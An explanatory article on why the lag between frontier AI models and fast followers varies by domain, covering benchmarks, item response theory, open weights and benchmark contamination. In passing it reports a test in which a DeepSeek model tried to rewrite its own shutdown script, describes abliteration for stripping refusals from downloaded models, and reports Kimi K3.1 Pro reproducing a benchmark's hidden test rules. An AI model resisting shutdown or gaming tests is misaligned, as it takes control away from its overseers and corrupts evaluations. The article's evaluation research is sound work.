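# Why the lag between frontier and fast-follower AI models differs by capability domain

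## Frontier models, fast followers and the gap between them

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and other companies match those models some months later. The lag varies by capability. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. It scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract reasoning puzzles that the test's makers keep off the public internet, and 32% to 71% on hard computer-security challenges.

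In the same month, V4 Pro was level with the leader on some tasks and far behind on others. CAISI combined all its tests and put it about eight months behind, which may be a fair average but is a poor guide to its lag on any one task.

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability of any model publicly released by a given date. A *fast follower* is a developer, or its model, that reaches the same capability months later. The *lag* is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a given score to when the follower matches it.

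### Who leads and who follows

Three American companies hold the frontier in December 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many tests into one score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The order depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 professional tasks, but call it bad at software engineering.

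| Developer | Country | Recent models | How people get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | developer's service only |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | developer's service only |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon | developer's service only |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | service and download |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | service and download |
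| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | service and download |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen series | service; download for part of the series |
| MiniMax | China | M series | service and download |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | service and download |

The followers are a mixed group. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud company. Z.ai began in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a company of Tsinghua University researchers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, though investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. Amazon joined on 1 December with Ergo. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo ranks first among American downloadable models, which include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark Open, on all seven coding tests in its announcement. France's Mistral also publishes downloadable models.

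### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or *weights*. Everything the model can do depends on their values.

*Pre-training* sets most of a model's parameters. The developer trains the network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting base model has picked up a great deal of knowledge and language but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

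*Post-training* makes the base model useful. Part of it is training the model to copy good answers. Another part, which has grown in importance, is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can do it, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Researchers call this kind of score a *verifiable reward*. Scoring is harder when a task takes hours or when only an expert can judge the work.

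Long tasks also strain the training infrastructure, because every scored attempt requires running the model from start to finish. Z.ai has published slime, the software it uses for this. SemiAnalysis describes it as asynchronous, meaning that the machines producing attempts and the machines updating the parameters don't have to wait for each other. Z.ai reports that similar engineering improvements more than doubled the speed of the whole training loop for GLM-5.3.

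During post-training, developers also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A follower can take a shortcut at this stage by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. All of this takes computing power, and followers have less of it.

### What a benchmark is

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The mathematics test in the DeepSeek comparison, OTIS-AIME, has 30 advanced high-school problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model must fix 489 real bugs from public software projects so that each project's tests pass. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite small programs in a different programming language.

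A benchmark can misstate the lag between models if it is too easy or if its questions are public. On a 30-problem test, the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem, so once every strong model scores that high, the test can no longer separate them. DeepSeek may have caught up in mathematics, or the test may be too easy to show the remaining gap. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident, and the score then overstates the model's ability. A *held-out* benchmark, whose questions are not public, mostly avoids this problem.

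A model's score also depends on how much effort it spends on reasoning before it answers, which users can set. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its index at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest, where each task cost about ten times as much. Most published comparisons use the top settings.

### Open and closed weights

A finished model is a set of files that hold its parameters. If the developer keeps the files on its own servers and sells access through a website or programming interface, the model is *closed*. If the developer publishes the files, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone can run it or train it further on their own data. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A model that large won't fit on an ordinary home computer, but a company or agency can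 rent the machines, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers.

Open-weight models are not quite the same as open-source models. Their developers usually keep the training data private, and the terms of use vary. DeepSeek publishes mainly under the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence.

Releasing a model's weights is hard to undo. A developer that keeps its weights private can patch the model, add a filter, block a customer or withdraw the model overnight, but no developer can do this to copies that others have already downloaded. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

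The safety measures are also weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can strip the safety controls from a downloaded model. One technique, *abliteration*, edits the parameters until the model stops refusing. The download also lacks the filters that the developer runs around its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which calls the hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

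Developers therefore have to address anything they want to prevent before they release a model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 with a policy that requires separate approvals for its hosted service and the download. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model at the time and with the leading closed models. A Chinese company could therefore sell a model as a service for some time, or permanently, without releasing its weights.

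### Three different gaps

"The gap" can mean the gap between open and closed models, between China and the United States, or between one closed developer and another. These are easy to confuse because the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open ones are Chinese. The scores that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October 2026 help separate them, because Moonshot was then selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, as a service but had not yet published its weights.

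| Comparison on 27 October 2026 | Scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Closed leader (Claude Opus 5.5) against the best models then available for download (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3) | 58 and 32 | 26 |
| US leader (Claude Opus 5.5) against China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58 and 46 | 12 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) against Google (Gemini 4 Argon) | 58 and 50 | 8 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5) against OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | 58 and 57 | 1 |

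Eight days later, Moonshot AI had released Kimi's weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The open-weight gap to the same leader fell from 26 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

Among downloadable models, however, China's best was about three months ahead of America's on 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached its score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

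Headlines tend to merge these gaps into one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, an AI evaluation site. The result was real and challenged estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. But it covered only one model and one skill, and Kimi K3 trailed badly at writing software exploits.

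Careful estimates of the lag can look contradictory. In May 2026, CAISI published its estimate that Chinese models trailed US models by eight months. At the end of the same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months. The two estimates compare different groups, but that probably explains little of the discrepancy, since the leading open models that spring were largely Chinese. The choice of tests and the method of converting scores into months are likelier reasons.

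Even rich, closed developers at the frontier lead in different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's combined capability score by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Some of a follower's uneven performance across subjects may likewise come from what it chose to work on rather than what it was unable to do.

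### Models the public has not seen

Every figure so far starts the clock on the day a developer released a model. Closed developers also hold models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The effect on the lag is simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader finishes a model at time *t*<sub>L</sub> and holds it for a period *h*<sub>L</sub> before release, and the follower finishes at *t*<sub>F</sub> and holds its model for *h*<sub>F</sub>. Then

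public lag = (*t*<sub>F</sub> + *h*<sub>F</sub>) − (*t*<sub>L</sub> + *h*<sub>L</sub>) = true lag + *h*<sub>F</sub> − *h*<sub>L</sub>

If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the follower finishes a comparable one in June and releases it in July, the lag between releases is three months but the lag between finished models is five. The release lag is too short whenever the leader holds its model longer than the follower does. People outside the companies don't know these holding periods well, so they can only guess at the size of the error.

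A small part of the holding period is visible for followers. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying the model through Moonshot's service on 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out. Raschka's lag for Kimi is 64 days when counted to the release of the weights, but it would be 52 days if counted to the start of the service.

A developer can also release a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On CAISI's exploit-building test, the follower GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. The follower's deficit is 20 percentage points if Mythos Preview is excluded and 36 if it counts as released.

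### What a forecaster has to answer

How long followers take to catch up depends on the domain, the comparison chosen and the date from which the lag is measured. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for open-weight models during 2026 range from four months overall to six or seven months in cyber tasks and about seven months in a visual test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. If that is right, the lag should depend on how easily outsiders can query the leader's model, and forecasters would watch that access. They would watch chips and budgets instead if computing power matters more.

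The length of the lag has practical consequences, some of which arrive before a follower catches up. GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier in October 2026 when Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes, already published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. A developer considering withholding a model also needs to know how long that would keep the ability out of general use, and the lag in mathematics may be no guide to the lag in exploits.

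## Turning benchmark scores into a lag in months

A developer that wants to know how long its lead will last needs to convert benchmark scores into months. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but it involves choices that can change the same model's estimated lag from two months to eight.

### The procedure

1. Choose a score that exists for both groups of models, either one benchmark or a combined index.
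2. Put the frontier group's models in order of release and keep only those that beat every earlier one. On a chart they form a staircase, the running best.
3. Take the follower's score *S* and its release date *D*.
4. Find *T*, the first date on which the running best reached *S* or more.
5. Subtract: lag = *D* − *T*.

Raschka follows these steps with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models released years apart on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at that level, came out on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the current lag was 93 days, and it grows by a day every day until a better follower appears.

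The best closed model on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi. The size of this lead does not affect the lag, which would still be 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 400, because the lag is counted from when a closed model first reached Kimi's level.

### When no earlier model has the same score

Frontier models come out weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two successive frontier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports both neighbours as a bracket. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 is a good example because Epoch AI has published scores for it and its neighbours on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

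| Model | Released | ECI | Days before Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 133 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | |

The standard procedure counts from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to reach Kimi K3's score, and gives a lag of 4.4 months. Counting from the model that scored just below Kimi K3 gives 5.3 months. Kimi K3's score is almost halfway between those two models' scores, so linear interpolation gives about 4.9 months. scaling01 prefers to fit one trend line to each country's leading models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. Trend lines are less affected by the timing of individual releases, but they take longer to reflect a real change in the trend.

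Uncertainty in the scores affects the lag more than the choice of neighbour does. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, the first model to match it is GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and the lag is 217 days, or just over seven months. If it is at the top, the first match is GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026, and the lag is 84 days, or just under three months. These limits are rough because they treat the closed models' scores as exact.

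Scores also change as new test results come in. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35 in May and 161.71 in September. At the frontier's recent rate of progress, that revision equals about two months.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark measures progress poorly over several years. Strong models reach its maximum score, and, as Epoch AI explains, bad and terrible models both score 0%. Models pass quickly through the useful range in between. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call every benchmark "a product of a particular era" and warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models.

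Item response theory (IRT) gets round this. Psychologists developed it for exams, where students may sit different papers and examiners still want to rank them. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

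A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI records which tasks each model solved, then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce those results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap to link them. For its DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

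CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and V4 Pro scores 800.

Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 is 261 points lower, which divides the odds by 10<sup>261/400</sup>, or about 4.5. Odds of 4 become 0.89, a 47% chance. V4 Pro is 460 points lower, which divides the odds by about 14 and leaves a 22% chance. The same gaps look quite different on easier and harder tasks:

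| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 80% | 47% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% |

V4 Pro is equally far behind in every row, yet the score gap is 58 percentage points in the middle row and about 10 in the others. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their score gaps usually fall in between. A gap in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test is.

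A saturated test also contributes little under this formula. In this kind of statistical model, the information that one question gives about capability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a question the AI model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time. A 30-question mathematics test on which a model scores 97% therefore gives about as much information as three or four questions that it solves half the time. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight in CAISI's calculation, but it provides much less than a fifth of the information that separates today's strongest models.

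The ECI applies the same principle to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 describes it, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes the method as stitching benchmarks together. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and cautions that only differences between scores are meaningful.

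Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes that are easy to confuse. Its Progress Index, which Raschka used, relies on IRT. Its better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests that changes from time to time and currently has nine.

### Why the published lags disagree

Headline estimates of the lag range from two to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) widens that range by applying the standard procedure to the Intelligence Index for every open model that set a new open record.

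| Estimate | Who is compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | 8 months |
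| Raschka | several flagship open models and closed models | May 2024 to December 2026 | about 2 to 6 months at release |
| yaroslavvb | record-setting open models and closed models | to June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months |

The estimates cover different models and years, so they are easier to compare for a single follower, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was level with models about two months old. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb matched it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is 2.2 months older. CAISI matched it to GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

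The choice of tests explains most of that spread. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems, where followers have been strong, carry 58% of the weight in the Intelligence Index. CAISI gave a fifth of its weight to computer security and another fifth to abstract reasoning puzzles, where V4 Pro was far behind. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

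Epoch AI's September scores make CAISI's result look less like an outlier. They put V4 Pro at 149.24 on the ECI, and the first closed model at that level was again GPT-5, 260 days earlier. V4 Pro was therefore more than eight months behind on this index too. Epoch AI's four-month average is lower for other reasons.

V4 Pro wasn't the best open model that spring. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.00, only 1.76 points higher. The first closed model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, which makes the lag 153 days instead of 260. The lag changes this much because the frontier barely moved between GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November. At the frontier's average speed, 1.76 points would have shortened the lag by about six weeks rather than three and a half months.

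Another part of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties. It refits its index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. An open model can therefore be slightly behind and still count as level. With a strict comparison of scores, Epoch AI's estimated lag rises from four months to six.

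The score gap supports the longer figure. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months. I think that six months is the better summary of Epoch AI's data for that period, and that four months is the shortest lag consistent with the data.

The three-month and seven-month averages are harder to reconcile, since both come from Epoch AI and cover nearly the same years. The three-month figure is for open models, including American ones, while the seven-month figure is for Chinese models. In mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, which brought the open lag to zero for a while. Epoch AI also averaged the three-month figure over score levels and the seven-month figure over days. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 for 14 months, and that wait counts for more in an average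 over days because it covers many days but few points on the index. The October estimate was also imprecise, at 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3.

### What one average hides

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take the date seriously, and was right not to, since Raschka's count on that day was 93 days. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement in the headline index had come from coding.

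CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, show the same thing on a smaller scale. CAISI found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old. The gap also varies between software engineering benchmarks, so averaging them would misrepresent both results. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, and 42% to 78% on the private PortBench.

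The ordering of domains isn't stable either. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds the later GLM-5.3 further behind in cyber than Epoch AI's general average of four months. The two organisations use different cyber tests and different rules for ties, which may explain the reversal. Narrow indexes also rest on less evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval than other models because its score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

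### Looking back and looking forward

Every lag so far has been backward-looking, measuring the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward-looking lag, the time until followers reach today's best model. The two lags are equal only if the frontier and the followers improve steadily at the same speed. If that speed is *g* points a year and the score gap is Δ points, both lags are Δ/*g* years.

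Suppose the leader releases a model that is *J* points better. The backward-looking lag doesn't change, because the follower's score and the date the frontier first reached that score are both the same as the day before. The forward-looking lag rises to (Δ + *J*)/*g*. If *g* is 14 points a year, a 5-point jump adds more than four months to the forward-looking lag.

Past releases show how much the two can differ, because the wait is now known. The figures here come from applying the standard procedure to Epoch AI's September scores.

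| Frontier model | Released | Best open model's lag that day | Wait until an open model matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 84 days | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 days | 286 days (Kimi K2.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 216 days | 240 days (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 239 days | 217 days (Kimi K3) |

A forecaster using the backward-looking lag would have expected followers to match o3 in four months, but they took more than nine. Followers matched GPT-5.2 Pro sooner than the lag implied, because their scores can jump too. Kimi K3 raised the open record by more than five points in one month. These waits depend on point estimates, so a slightly different score could shift any of them by weeks.

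scaling01 tried the forward-looking calculation in July 2026 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which dates from April. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was then about five months. Extending the trend for Chinese models gave a match in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview appeared, and Moonshot's own steeper trend gave late December 2026, or 8.6 months.

Moonshot seems to have been quicker than the forecast. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had placed within a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are that close, Moonshot took about seven months to match Mythos Preview, longer than the backward-looking lag suggested. This is only a rough check because it combines results from two indexes.

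A month of lag also represents a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 a year since. A four-month lag was therefore a gap of about 2 points before that date and is nearly 5 now. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete half the time, as the evaluator METR measures it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar result directly from METR's data, with a lag of about 4.4 months, during which the closed models' task length grows 1.74-fold. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that "the months are denser now" and guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had.

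## Checking whether the benchmark favours the follower

Converting scores to months assumes the scores are accurate. If training on a benchmark's questions has inflated a follower's score, the first frontier model to match it is too recent and the estimated lag is too short. Contamination that raises every model's score equally would hardly change the lag, so a tester has to show that the follower gained more from it than the leader did, not just that the follower's training data contains test questions.

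### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks four Chinese base models, from Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, for leaked test questions. Testers normally show a base model a few solved examples and then one question. Here the model is allowed to keep writing after it answers, and a base model will naturally produce more questions in the same style. If those match other questions in the test set word for word, with the reference answers, the test set was almost certainly in the model's training data.

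Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and kept a typo from one of the originals. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 35% of the main set of GPQA, a graduate-level science test. DeepSeek's V4 Flash base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

The paper then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3. This rescoring is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but it also misses anything the model remembers and doesn't write out. The results suggest that public tests of this kind would overstate Baidu's ability by a lot and DeepSeek's only slightly.

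Closed developers rarely give outsiders a base model, so this check usually can't be run on the leaders' models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a different test, on one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about the benchmark's bug fixes for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

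The leaders have also seen SWE-Bench Verified, so the question is who gains more from having seen it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the benchmark's software projects by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code without changing its behaviour. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. To check that the disguise didn't simply make the tasks harder, they also applied it to tasks newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and the model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. Every model scored lower on the disguised version of SWE-Bench Verified.

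| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop | Input tokens per task, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 66,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 178,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 1,047,000 |

DeepSeek's model lost least, the opposite of what one would expect if memorisation were inflating its score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way the model explores a project at length, running small experiments as it goes, which lets it navigate unfamiliar code. The study used default settings and mostly small models, so the result may not carry over to flagship models.

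### Training for the test

A developer can also train on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself, a practice often called *benchmaxxing*. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count this as one of five kinds of contamination and argue that keeping a test private prevents only one of them, the presence of the test questions in training data. A model can still learn the pattern of the questions, read their source documents, learn the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or find the answers during the test, for example on the web.

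Researchers can check for benchmaxxing by changing a task in ways that shouldn't matter to a model with the underlying skill. MaxxBench does this to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, with changes such as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Either the original scores are inflated or the changed tasks are harder. Because the comparison includes no closed model, it can't show that the benchmark understates the lag.

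Kimi K3.1 Pro has even stated rules that are in a benchmark's hidden tests but not in the task instructions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models tasks in a command-line terminal and grades the results with hidden tests. One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the instructions don't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary work it stated hidden rules like these on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An earlier audit found that it kept following such a rule even after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

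Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably learned the rules in post-training. Reinforcement learning with those tests as the reward would teach them, and so would a leaked copy. The estimate that open weights are only 93 days behind is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Benchleaking* doesn't estimate how many points the recall adds, and until someone does, 93 days is better treated as a lower limit.

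Other checks take fewer resources. *SWE-rebench* (2025) continuously collects new software issues, so testers can compare a model's score on old tasks with its score on tasks that didn't exist when it was trained. DeepSeek's models led the other open models on both old and new tasks in 2025. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared each successful solution with the original human one, since a model working from memory would tend to copy it, and found little resemblance for the leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and then on its sequel, released this year. The top models still did reasonably well on the sequel.

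### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead with accurate numbers by leaving out the tests on which its model does badly. To check for this, an outsider can choose a set of tests before seeing any results.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and about two months behind the frontier. On the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, it was about eight months behind. There's no sign that DeepSeek's figures were false, since CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro was also within a point of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on mathematics and science. Its large deficits were on three tests that DeepSeek's report didn't feature.

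| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Who can see the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | test's makers and a few third parties |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 60% | 44% | CAISI |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 46% | 32% | public |

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

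A developer's choice of benchmarks doesn't always make much difference. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, and by scaling01's count it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That would make it roughly second, while Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. American developers have the same habits. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that anyone relying on the figures published in early September would have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better than GPT-6 at agentic coding and far better than Claude Fable 5.1.

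Critics of the report from CAISI, a US government agency, see a different kind of selection in its finding that American models do best on tests that only the US government can run. An evaluator might also unintentionally fix more setup bugs for some models than for others, and a Chinese evaluator might reach the opposite result.

CAISI didn't pick the tests after seeing the scores. One of the tests that critics call secret, CTF-Archive, is public according to CAISI's July report, and an independent foundation made ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as on PortBench. But choosing the tests beforehand doesn't show that the mix is fair, or that CAISI debugged every model's setup with equal care. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help.

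*LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off. Anyone can check the work on an open test, but developers can also train models on its questions. Keeping the test closed prevents that, but outsiders then have to trust the results. One compromise is to publish the questions late. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a test about company annual reports. The test's makers kept the questions and answers off the web until its formal release. After that, outsiders can repeat the work, but the test is spoiled for later models, which can train on the questions.

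### Private tests against public ones

If public benchmarks generally favour followers, the lag should be longer on private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle checked this in May 2026 using about 110 data points from 8 private and 9 public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Ihle set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

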